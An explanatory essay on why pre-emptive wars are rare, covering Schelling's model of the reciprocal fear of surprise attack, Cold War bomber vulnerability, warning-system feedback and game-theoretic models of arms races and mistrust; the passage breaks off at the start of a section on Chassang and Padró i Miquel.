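# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack and the rarity of pre-emptive wars

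## What a pre-emptive war is and where the fear of surprise attack came from

A pre-emptive war is one that a state starts because it thinks its enemy is about to attack and it wants to strike first. Both sides may prefer peace to any war. But if whoever strikes first does much better than whoever strikes second, even a modest doubt about the other side's plans is a reason to strike, and the other side, knowing this, has a reason too. The economist Thomas Schelling examined whether this reasoning could lead two rational opponents to war in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force.

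If the reasoning is right, pre-emptive wars should be fairly common, because armies have often gained from surprise and governments have often misread each other. Yet the best-known count includes only three. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's legacy, concludes that true surprise attacks, with no warning, no provocation and no connection to a running political dispute, are extremely rare. Surprise attacks are not always pre-emptive, since an aggressor that does not fear being attacked can still use surprise. So either large advantages from striking first are rarer than strategists supposed, or something holds states back even when they have one.

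### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

The number of pre-emptive wars depends on how the term is defined. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive attacks by motive. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an attack that the attacker thinks is imminent, which in practice means days or weeks away, and its purpose is to gain the advantage of striking first or deny it to the enemy. In a preventive attack, the attacker sees a rival growing stronger and would rather fight now than later from a weaker position, whether or not the rival plans to attack. Levy sums up this motive as "better now than later". Pre-emptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want war in the short term to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

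Whether a war is pre-emptive depends on what the attacker anticipates and wants, so the attacker's belief does not have to be accurate. A government that attacks on a mistaken report of enemy preparations has still pre-empted. If the enemy really was about to strike but the attacker did not suspect it, the attack was not pre-emptive, even if the attacker discovers the enemy's plans afterwards.

Israel has made both pre-emptive and preventive attacks. Its attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, is the standard case of pre-emption. Its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon it could use that year and Israel acted to stop it from getting one.

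Many cases are harder to classify. Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block the rising power of Russia, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that the blame would fall elsewhere. A state with a preventive motive can wait in this way, but letting the other side go first defeats the purpose of pre-emption. Levy prefers the terms "preventive motive" and "preventive strategy" to "preventive war" because most wars have several causes, and he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself. The same caution ought to apply to pre-emption. Any list of pre-emptive wars depends on some scholar's judgement that fear of an imminent attack was the main cause of each, and a stricter or looser standard will produce a different list.

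The two motives also call for different remedies. A state is less afraid of an imminent attack if its forces can survive one or if it can see that nobody is preparing one. Neither does much to reassure a state that expects a rival to outmatch it in ten years. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, tied the strength of the preventive motive to a state's expectations about how fast it is declining, how far behind it will end up and how likely a later war is. A state could be pessimistic about all three even if it were certain that its rival was not preparing an attack.

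### Some terms, and how to read a payoff table

The *first-strike advantage* is how much better a side does in a war if it strikes first than if its enemy does. Because this compares two wars, not war with peace, the advantage can be large even when both sides much prefer peace. In the nuclear case, it is reduced mainly by a *retaliatory force*, meaning weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and hit back. *Crisis stability* is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely.

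James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), adds perception to the definition of crisis stability. In his definition, a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. Stability therefore depends on the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of missiles, but also on emotion, bad advice and poor communication. Acton suspects that Cold War analysts neglected the last three partly because nobody could quantify them.

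The *security dilemma* is the broader problem that steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A state that fears for its missiles may build more of them so that some will survive an attack. Its rival sees a larger arsenal and cannot be sure what it is for.

Arguments about pre-emption often use a table of payoffs. Two sides, A and B, each choose whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will do. A chooses the row and B chooses the column. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers here are invented.

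| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best move depends on which column B chooses. If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 3 by striking, so A should wait. If B strikes, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by striking, so A should strike. Comparing B's payoffs along each row gives the same result. The table therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing only its own move. In one, both sides wait, and in the other, both strike. Peace is better for both sides, but it lasts only as long as each is confident enough that the other will wait. The first-strike advantage in this table is 3, the difference between striking a side that waits (3) and waiting while the other side strikes (0).

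If a side striking alone gets 5 instead of 3, each side does better by striking whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other strikes. Both therefore strike and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, usually told as a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

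The historian Benjamin Wilson points out in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) that if the prisoner's dilemma were an accurate picture of the nuclear standoff, as many people have taken it to be, nuclear war would be all but inevitable. Neither Schelling nor anyone else who accepted the idea of stability believed that it was. The two sets of numbers differ in whether a side would attack an enemy that it knew to be peaceful. It would with a 5 in the table, but with a 3 it would strike only out of fear. The puzzle about pre-emptive war concerns the table with the 3.

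### Bombers on the ground

The question became urgent in the 1950s because of how the United States based its bombers. In 1953 it had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had about 120, according to Michael Gerson's opening chapter in the Colby and Gerson volume. But only aircraft could deliver them then, and in a crisis the United States planned to fly its bombers to overseas bases, refuel them, load the bombs and send them on. Many of those bases lay within Soviet reach, so preparing for war would have made the bombers easier to destroy. The planes stood close together to save space, near the fuel tanks and repair shops. A team led by Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers sent overseas.

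Making the bombers safe would take years and a great deal of money, so the stopgap was to get them off the ground first. American planners had ruled out preventive war, but Gerson finds that pre-emption was central to their war plans by the early 1950s. President Eisenhower argued that if conflict was impending, the United States should "knock out their SAC first", using the initials of the US Strategic Air Command to mean the Soviet bomber force. American bombers could be called back after take-off, but he said a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off" if it waited.

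Eisenhower also tried to remove the source of the fear. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. This open-skies proposal rested on the fairly new idea that the United States would be safer if Soviet leaders, as well as American ones, could see that no attack was coming. The Soviet government refused. It objected that the scheme did nothing to curb the arms race, left out America's allies, and could give a state the information it needed to plan a surprise attack. Suspicion of American motives no doubt played a part, but the last objection had some merit, since a map showing where the bombers were would also show an attacker what to hit.

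Meanwhile the bombers had to be ready to take off on shorter and shorter notice. By late 1957, Wilson reports, up to a third of the American force was on fifteen-minute alert. Leaving quickly protected the planes, but a force that must leave within minutes of a warning will sometimes leave on a false alarm. Wohlstetter had recommended a precaution called "fail-safe", under which bombers flew to a set point and went further only if they received a special order. When the head of Strategic Air Command briefed the National Security Council on the procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets, unsure what such a flight meant, might launch their own weapons in reply.

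The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described much the same accident in public that month. If Soviet bombers also took off on a false warning, he said, the two fleets would meet over the Arctic, and each would conclude that the other side's attack had begun. Gromyko was relying on a mistaken press report that American bombers had repeatedly set out for the Soviet Union because of meteors and other stray radar images, but his scenario did not depend on the report being true.

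### The delicate balance and the Geneva talks

Most Western commentators at the time thought the fear of surprise attack was exaggerated. They supposed that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, arguing that deterrence depends on the force the victim would have left after an attack, rather than the number of weapons it had before the war. One journalist had written that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten planes were dispersed and in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving a Soviet attack on that scale would be about one in a million.

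Surviving an attack was only one of six requirements a retaliatory force had to meet to deter it. It also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Wohlstetter compared a standoff in which both sides' forces were vulnerable to a gun duel in an old Western. Each side could come through unharmed by shooting first and had little hope otherwise, so any delay was extremely risky. Protected retaliatory forces would reduce both sides' need to hurry, because the side that fired first would still suffer catastrophic damage.

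The *Foreign Affairs* version of Wohlstetter's paper (1959) contains a good example of the security dilemma. The United States was about to place medium-range missiles in Europe, partly to reassure its allies. Wohlstetter doubted that the missiles could survive a Soviet attack, but they would be close enough to the Soviet Union to be formidable in a surprise attack. Soviet planners might reasonably take them for first-strike weapons, so missiles meant to deter a war could help to provoke one. Wohlstetter also thought that dispersing weapons and keeping them on alert made a deliberate attack less tempting but an accidental war somewhat more likely.

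He had little faith in open skies. Aerial photographs could reveal slow and bulky preparations, but a force that was always ready didn't need to make them, and a camera could not "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet".

Wohlstetter's draft circulated among the officials and advisers preparing for a conference on surprise attack. Five Western and five Eastern countries met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958. The American side wanted a technical discussion of inspection. The Soviet side said that inspection would at best give warning of an attack. It wanted to address what it saw as the causes, and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and banning nuclear weapons in Germany. The delegations never agreed on the meeting's purpose, and it ended with nothing settled.

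The preparations had more effect than the talks. An American working group concluded that a country's freedom from the threat of surprise attack depended heavily on how vulnerable its own retaliatory forces were. The group stated this in general terms, so it applied to the Soviet Union too, which meant that each side had an interest in the other's weapons being safe. In 1960 Schelling reported in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that thinking about arms control had changed widely, and that much of the change was due to the attention given to surprise attack.

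*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces the fear of surprise attack to a poor reading of history. Strategists remembered Pearl Harbor as an attack that came without warning, although American demands on Japan had made war likely for months and both governments knew it. The surprise was where Japan attacked. Gerson adds that American analysts assumed, on very little evidence, that Soviet leaders would reason about vulnerable forces just as they did. That assumption may have been right anyway. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, not least because Soviet leaders were convinced that the Americans planned to pre-empt them. For some years, then, each side had plans to strike first if it believed the other was about to, and neither carried them out.

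## Schelling's model of reciprocal fear

Schelling (1960) reprinted the surprise-attack paper as chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* and added a chapter on what governments could do about the danger. The paper opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. He may also think the householder will fire in self-defence because the householder expects the burglar to shoot. Each could end up firing in self-defence, though neither had any other reason to fire.

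Intuitively, fear of this kind should grow. A temptation too weak to make either person shoot might get stronger once each allows for the other's temptation, and stronger again once each realises that the other has done the same. Schelling accepted that people might sense that a situation was explosive and "respond by exploding", but he was looking for a spiral produced by correct reasoning. The same problem faces business partners who could each run off with the firm's money, and gang members who might inform on the others before the others silence them.

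### Why nobody can add up the chain of guesses

An obvious model of the burglar gives each link in the chain its own probability. P₁ is the chance that he wants to shoot, P₂ is the chance that he thinks the householder wants to shoot, P₃ is the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he wants to shoot, and so on. If any one link is enough to make him fire, the overall chance that he fires is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, with one factor for each link the householder considers.

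Nothing in the situation determines the probabilities of the later links, so each must be guessed separately, and the result depends heavily on those guesses. If every link has a probability of 0.1, an endless chain makes shooting certain. If the first link has a probability of 0.1 and each later link is half as likely as the one before, the total probability is about 0.19. The householder has no grounds for preferring one pattern to the other. Schelling therefore looked for a model that started from only a few assumed numbers and derived each side's expectations about the other from them.

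### When to hold fire

Schelling set the value of peace at 1 and the value of a war in which both sides attack simultaneously at 0. A side that attacks successfully by surprise gets h, and its victim gets −h.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| **A attacks** | h, −h | 0, 0 |

As long as h is less than 1, both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. The first-strike advantage is 2h.

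Schelling then gave each side a background chance, P, of attacking even when its best move was to wait. P could represent irrationality, an accidental launch, or the possibility that the side secretly preferred war. He assumed that both sides know both chances because he wanted to see whether a known danger would create further fear, though this may seem to assume away the doubt that causes the problem.

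Suppose B intends to wait but may attack anyway with chance P. If A attacks, it gets h when B holds off and 0 when B attacks too, which is worth (1 − P)h on average. If A waits, it gets 1 when B holds off and −h when B attacks, which is worth (1 − P) − Ph. Waiting is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h.

The Ph terms cancel, leaving P < 1 − h. A should hold fire only while B's chance of attacking anyway is below 1 − h.

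The rule also follows from comparing two mistakes. A side that attacks when the other would have kept the peace loses 1 − h. A side that waits when the other attacks loses h. Waiting is better if the odds of an attack are lower than the ratio of the first loss to the second. In the invented table used earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both losses are 1, so each side should wait as long as it thinks the other is more likely to wait than to attack.

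When h is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.5. The next table compares a side's two choices when its rival means to wait and both sides have the same background chance of attack. The figures for waiting allow for the side's own chance of attacking by mistake.

| h | Each side's background chance | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | What both sides do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Wait |
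| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Attack |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Attack |

When h rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.1. A background chance of 0.2, which was harmless at the lower value of h, now makes both sides attack. Each gets 0, when each could have had 0.64 by waiting. The only change is in what surprise can achieve, since peace is just as valuable as before and neither side has become more hostile.

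One dangerous side is enough to make both attack. Suppose h is 0.5, A's background chance of attacking is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. If B considered only A's background chance, it would rather wait, because waiting is worth 0.46 to it and attacking 0.40. But B's high background chance gives A good reason to attack. B can work this out, so it attacks too.

### Why the fear does not build up

If both background chances are below the threshold, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so it has no need to fear the other's fear, or the other's fear of its own. If either chance is above the threshold, at least one side already has a reason to attack, and the longer chain of guesses adds nothing. The total danger therefore either stays at the background level or jumps to certainty. For example, when h is 0.5, the two sides wait if their chances are both 0.49 but go to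 war if they are both 0.51.

Schelling also tried breaking the game into many turns, in which A chooses whether to attack or wait, then B does, then A again. As in the chain of guesses, each side must think about what the other will do next and what the other will expect after that. But the players can work backwards from the last turn. Whoever moves last has nothing left to fear and will choose to wait. The side that moves just before knows this, so it need only worry about the last mover's background chance of attacking. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

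More turns can still be dangerous if each one brings its own risk. A risk of 0.05 per turn compounds to 0.23 over five turns and 0.64 over twenty. With h at 0.5, the players would wait throughout the shorter game, but in the longer one whoever moved first would attack at once. The longer game is more dangerous only because its total background risk is higher. Spreading the same total over more turns would make no difference.

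According to Wilson, this result disappointed Schelling, who had set out to find an escalating fear. It is still one of the paper's more useful results, because it means that a first-strike advantage doesn't by itself make attack rational, even for a side that knows its rival might attack by mistake. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, later studied games that are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, and identified four general conditions that ensure this stability.

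The result depends on some generous assumptions, though. Schelling assumed that if both sides see that peace is the best outcome for both, both will wait. But this table, like the earlier one, also has an equilibrium in which both attack, and the arithmetic doesn't rule it out. He admitted that the assumption was questionable when peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise, since one side might attack just to be safe, or for fear that the other would. He counted this possibility as part of the background chance. That is too convenient, because the model starts from the background chance, which then already includes some of the fear he was trying to explain.

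The model also requires each side to know both background chances. *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2010) examines what changes when the two sides have different information about their situation.

Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, makes the more basic objection that Schelling's table is the wrong one. Field argues that the nuclear standoff was a prisoner's dilemma for purely self-interested players, as the mathematician John von Neumann believed. On that view, such players should have attacked immediately, and peace lasted because people do not behave as the theory assumes. Field thinks any chance of destroying the enemy's ability or will to retaliate is enough to create the dilemma. In Schelling's table that chance is not enough, because attacking a peaceful enemy is better than not attacking only if h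 is greater than 1.

Even a very attractive victory may not meet that condition, because surprise can fail. If victory is worth 1.5 but surprise works only half the time, attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.75, and each side should wait while the other's background chance is below 0.25. Schelling worked through this case in a footnote. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a government would expect to gain from a surprise attack. When two countries both had hydrogen bombs, it is hard to believe that either expected an attack to be worth more than peace.

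### Nervousness and false alarms

Fear can build up if people shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation. The householder sees that the burglar might shoot and becomes nervous, which makes an unintended shot more likely. The burglar notices and becomes more nervous, which frightens the householder further. Each person's chance of shooting rises with the other's, although neither decides to shoot. Schelling noted that he had left out the possibility that the burglar has wet ammunition or forgot to load his gun, which would give the householder less reason to fire if he knew about it.

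A government can behave like the nervous householder even if each of its members is calm. Suppose a council votes on whether to attack. Its members disagree about how much danger justifies an attack, and chance affects who turns up. As the threat grows, more members favour attack and a majority becomes more likely. The rival's council sees this and becomes more likely to vote for attack too. Elsewhere in the book, Schelling observes that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is present and which studies the staff have finished.

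Schelling still wanted a version for a single, rational decision-maker, and found it in the warning system. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and set off a war. Better equipment can reduce both errors. With any given equipment, though, a side that requires less evidence before responding will miss fewer attacks but suffer more false alarms. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely can therefore sensibly decide to require less evidence, which also makes it more likely to attack by mistake.

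Suppose, using invented numbers, that a side can choose between two settings. The cautious setting detects 50 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a mistaken attack. The sensitive setting detects 80 per cent and has a 3 per cent chance. Let h be 0.9, and let the rival's system detect 80 per cent of attacks. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking, Schelling's formula gives the cautious setting a value of 0.920 and the sensitive one 0.918, so the side stays cautious. If the rival's chance of attacking rises to 10 per cent, the values become 0.848 and 0.860, so the side switches to the sensitive setting and triples its own chance of attacking by mistake.

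The rival can now make the same calculation and, because it faces a greater danger, has a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Neither government has chosen war. Schelling allowed that a side may occasionally become more cautious instead. A more alert rival is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would be worse for the attacker, and this can outweigh the extra danger.

### The multiplier

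How strongly each side reacts determines whether these adjustments die away. A side's reaction slope is the rise in its chance of mistaken attack for each one-point rise in the rival's chance. In the example above, a 5-point rise in the rival's chance led to a 2-point rise, a slope of 0.4.

Suppose both slopes are 0.5, and a faulty new radar adds 1 point to A's chance of attacking. B responds with half a point, A with a quarter, B with an eighth, and so on. A's chance ends up higher by 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1.33 points. The general formula for this multiplier is

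1 / (1 − the product of the two reaction slopes).

With both slopes at 0.9, the same faulty radar raises A's chance by about 5.3 points. With both at 0.99, it raises A's chance by about 50 points. If the product of the slopes reaches 1, the sum grows without limit, and each side keeps responding to the other until something outside the formula stops them.

Because the formula multiplies the two slopes, one side that reacts weakly can keep the multiplier low even when the other reacts strongly. If A doesn't react at all, the multiplier is 1 whatever B's slope is. If A's slope is 0.2 and B's is 3, the multiplier is still only 2.5. Schelling didn't estimate the slopes for any real pair of countries. His model shows how rational governments could be drawn into a spiral, but it doesn't show how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to one.

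The mathematics of Schelling's model came from economics. When a firm invests an extra million pounds, the people it pays spend part of the money, the recipients spend part of that, and so on, so national income rises by more than a million. John Maynard Keynes made this multiplier central to his theory of the economy. Wilson shows that Schelling trained as a Keynesian in the 1940s and spent those years studying models in which two quantities, such as national income and total demand, adjust to each other. In 1946 he called a system without a finite multiplier "explosive". He used the same word in the surprise-attack paper, which he wrote in London in early 1958 while on leave from Yale. Yet when Wilson asked him about it late in life, he saw no connection between the two.

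Economists rejected models that made the economy explode because they could see that it was usually fairly steady. Nuclear strategists had no comparable record of crises to justify expecting stability, although the formula Schelling borrowed from economics could still be right. Wilson thinks Schelling's Keynesian background helps explain his confidence that deterrence could withstand shocks.

Each side in the model also oddly keeps assuming that the rival's setting will stay where it is, even though it moves every time. Schelling's undergraduate teacher, William Fellner, had criticised a classic model of two competing firms for the same assumption, since the firms would surely begin to doubt it. Schelling offered an alternative in which each side knows what the other's warning system can do but cannot see how the other has set it. Each side then chooses once, and the stable result of the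 step-by-step version is also an equilibrium of this one. Governments can therefore reach the final level of danger without repeatedly making the same mistake, although the gradual rise to that level does depend on their repeating it.

At that equilibrium each side's warning system is more sensitive than the other side would like, and both would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive. If two sides had the same background chance of attack and had to use identical warning systems, their best agreement would be to have no warning systems at all. Each would lose some protection against surprise, but the other would lose as much, and there would be no false alarms. This conclusion fails if h is greater than 1, because without warning systems a surprise attack would always work and would be worth more than peace. If the background chances differ, the side less likely to attack may want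 to keep some warning.

### What Schelling proposed

Governments could not just agree to be slower to attack, because a rival cannot inspect how long they would wait or how much evidence they would demand before striking. There is also no penalty for cheating, since the first sign of it might be the war itself. Schelling therefore looked for changes that the other side could see.

One was for a side to reduce its own ability to attack by surprise. Suppose h is 0.5, A's background chance is 0.2 and B's is 0.6. Attacking is worth 0.20 to A and waiting only 0.12, so A attacks. B expects this and attacks as well, and both get 0. If A had no ability to surprise B, attacking would be worth 0 to A and waiting 0.08. A would wait, B would know it, and both would be better off. This works only if B can see that A has lost the ability.

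Schelling also suggested paying for the rival's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business. Likewise, a richer country might do better to improve its enemy's radar than to leave the enemy insecure and prone to false alarms.

Schelling warned, however, that some improvements would be "perverse innovations". A system may produce fewer false alarms for any given rate of detection and still lead to more mistaken attacks, because its owner can change the setting afterwards. In the earlier example, a side facing a 5 per cent chance of attack kept to the cautious setting, with its 1 per cent chance of a mistaken attack. Suppose engineers halve the false-alarm risk of the sensitive setting, from 3 per cent to 1.5. That setting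 is now worth 0.929, against 0.920 for the cautious one, so the side switches to it. Its warning system is better, but it is now more likely to start a war by accident, which gives its rival a new reason to worry.

Protecting retaliatory forces avoids this problem. In the model, protection lowers h, so missing an attack does less harm and a side has less reason to make its warning system more sensitive. The idea is not in the 1958 paper, and Wilson finds no evidence that Schelling knew of RAND's work on protecting bombers when he wrote the paper. He learned about that work after moving to RAND late that summer, while Wohlstetter was taking up the word "stability" from him. By December Schelling was arguing that the balance was stable only when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back, a definition he repeated in chapter 10. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that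 historians still disagree about who thought of stability first, but Schelling had his theory of mutual alarm before he learned of the remedy that made it famous.

The remedy led Schelling to some conclusions that conflicted with ordinary thinking about disarmament. He concluded that accurate weapons aimed at missiles and bombers gave their owner a reason to strike first, while weapons that could only kill civilians did not. He also thought the United States should search hard for ways to detect submarines but hope that none existed, because Soviet leaders would be less afraid of an American attack if their submarines were safe.

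He even argued that a high limit on missiles might be safer than a low one. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each missile fired at it has an even chance of destroying one of its own. If it has 200, the enemy needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A country would therefore have to hide many more missiles to cheat successfully if the limit were high. The calculation assumes that the enemy fires everything at once and cannot see which targets it has already destroyed. Schelling called it greatly simplified and did not think it justified arms races in general.

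Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, applied the same reasoning to accidents. "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote, so governments needed both to prevent accidents and to give frightened leaders time. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes, but a country whose bombers were safely airborne could wait to find out what a strange radar signal meant, and its enemy would know that it could wait.

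Schelling's last remedy drew on the idea behind Eisenhower's open-skies proposal, that each side should let the other see that no attack was coming. Most inspection schemes are designed to catch a party that is hiding something, but in a false alarm both sides are innocent and want to prove it, so they need different arrangements. For example, a bomber fleet that normally tried to avoid enemy radar might fly where the radar could identify it, if the other side did the same.

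Schelling did not expect inspection alone to do much. Missiles were cutting warning time to minutes, and inspectors who could see that a force was not preparing to attack could also see when it was unable to defend itself. Hurricane winds, for example, had once disabled a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force. It would have been much more dangerous for the Soviet Union to learn of such damage the same morning than to know only that it sometimes happened.

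Even an accurate warning was of limited use unless a government could respond to it safely. It could put more bombers in the air and hope that the enemy would give up, but the crews would tire and the planes would have to land. If both sides had gone on full alert, each might be afraid to stand down first. Schelling wanted them to plan in advance how to stand down in step, and to have people and equipment ready to confirm that both were doing so. He suggested that if the two countries ever agreed to stop nuclear tests, they should give the inspectors enough transport and communications to monitor a stand-down in a crisis as well.

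## How doubt about the other side's motives can start an attack

One reason fear did not build up in Schelling's model is that each side knew how likely the other was to attack. Governments seldom know this. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of doubt. Mistrust is doubt about what a rival wants or how strong it is. Misperception is an imperfect view of what the rival is doing, and misunderstanding is doubt about how the rival has interpreted earlier events. Schelling's example of a radar operator who mistakes a seagull for a plane is a case of misperception. Mistrust can produce the growing fear that Schelling first set out to find, even if both sides have perfect radar.

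### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone

In Schelling's model, a side that values a successful surprise attack at h should wait as long as it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is below 1 − h. Suppose that each side knows its own h but not its rival's. Suppose also that 5 per cent of governments would attack whatever they expected their rival to do, and that the rest have values of h spread evenly between 0 and 1.

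A government with an h of 0.97 will attack if the danger is above 3 per cent. It faces a danger of at least 5 per cent, so it attacks, as does every other government with an h above 0.95. This brings the attacking share to 9.75 per cent. A government with an h of 0.92 would have waited if the danger were 5 per cent, but at 9.75 per cent it attacks too. Governments in its position bring the share to 14.3 per cent. The share passes half at the thirteenth step and keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

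These are all steps in each side's reasoning, so nothing has to happen between them. By the end, even a government with very little to gain from surprise will attack a rival that is probably much like itself.

The result changes completely if h never exceeds 0.8. Even the most tempted of the ordinary governments then waits until the danger reaches 20 per cent, so the 5 per cent who would attack regardless provoke no one else, and the share stays at 5 per cent. As in Schelling's table, there is a second equilibrium in which all attack, but here it lasts only if each side is nearly certain that the other will attack. If each side expected 90 per cent of governments to attack, only 88 per cent would want to, and the expected share would keep falling until it reached 5 per cent. The gap in temptation would not be enough, though, if a quarter of governments would attack regardless, because the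 spread would then start again and reach everyone.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found the general condition for a complete spread. Their model is about arming, although they suggest it could also describe the start of a war. Two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d. Building costs c, which only that government knows, and building alone brings a small gain, µ. A government whose c is below µ builds no matter what it expects its rival to do. All the others would prefer that nobody built, but would build if they were sure their rival would, because c is always less than d.

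Let F(c) be the share of governments whose costs are below c. Everyone builds, however few the original aggressors, if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

The left side is what a government expects to lose by staying unarmed if every government with lower costs builds. The right side is its own cost of building. If d is 10 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, a government with a cost of 4 thinks half its possible rivals have lower costs. It expects to lose 5 by staying unarmed, so it builds. If only 5 per cent of governments had costs below 4, it would expect to lose 0.5 and would hold off. Building stops spreading when too few governments have lower costs to make the next one build.

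The range of doubt therefore matters more than the number of aggressors. The condition fails if each government has a fairly good idea of the other's costs of arming, or if just one government's costs are public. So one government would protect both if it could prove that it was reluctant to arm.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that arms spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments arm even though they understand the spiral perfectly. Real governments may not understand it so well. In the example with h, a leader who thought only two steps ahead would put the danger at 14 per cent, and most governments would still wait.

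A common name for this situation is the Hobbesian trap. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, use the term for a cycle in which fear of attack leads to more weapons, which increase the fear until someone is tempted to strike first. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed "diffidence", meaning distrust, among the main causes of quarrel.

### What talk can do

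Talking might not help. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they have no direct consequences and bind nobody. Every government in the model wants its rival to stay unarmed, so even aggressors will claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would be certain if all the more aggressive governments were supposed to say "hawk" and all the more peaceful ones "dove".

In the arrangement that does work, the most aggressive governments and the most peaceful ones send the same message. Very tough governments, which have the lowest costs, and normal governments, which have the highest, both say "dove". Only the fairly tough governments in between say "hawk". If both sides say "hawk", neither builds. If the messages differ, both build. If both sides say "dove", normal governments stay unarmed and very tough ones build.

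Each group has a reason to keep to this. A very tough government wants to be the only one armed, so it says "dove" to pass for a normal government. A normal government would get into more arms races by saying "hawk". A fairly tough government most wants to avoid guessing wrong, and once it has said "hawk" it knows exactly what its rival will do. Because the fairly tough governments say "hawk", there is a gap between the very tough and normal governments that say "dove", much like the gap that stopped the spread when h never exceeded 0.8.

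The drawback is that a normal government will sometimes stay unarmed while a very tough one builds weapons. No arrangement of this kind can prevent that, because an aggressor would lose its advantage by revealing itself. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one without intending to keep to the limit.

They also prove that the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as governments that would arm regardless become rarer. For example, if costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1.5 and about 1 per cent of governments would arm regardless, both sides stay unarmed only 68 per cent of the time. Raising that to 94 per cent requires cutting the share of such governments to about one in 4,500. These figures come from the better of two equilibria with the same messages. In the other, peace holds only about half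 the time when such governments are very rare. There is also always an equilibrium in which both governments ignore the messages.

Talk is less likely to help when a government is deciding whether to attack. If the first-strike advantage is large enough, the government may want to attack even a peaceful rival, and reassurance won't change that. Talk also can't fix a faulty warning system. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that a side that expects aggression becomes more aggressive itself when the first-mover advantage is large and both sides would lose little from a conflict. Otherwise, it becomes more inclined to back down. The earlier model, in which fear spreads from one side to the other, is therefore a doubtful description of two nuclear powers, for whom any war would be ruinous.

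### Why more weapons may not deter

Two governments can understand each other's character well and still be unsure how the other sees the situation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel modelled two armed groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. Each group's predatory motive is what it would gain by attacking a rival that stays peaceful. Its pre-emptive motive is how much better it does by attacking than by staying peaceful when its rival attacks.

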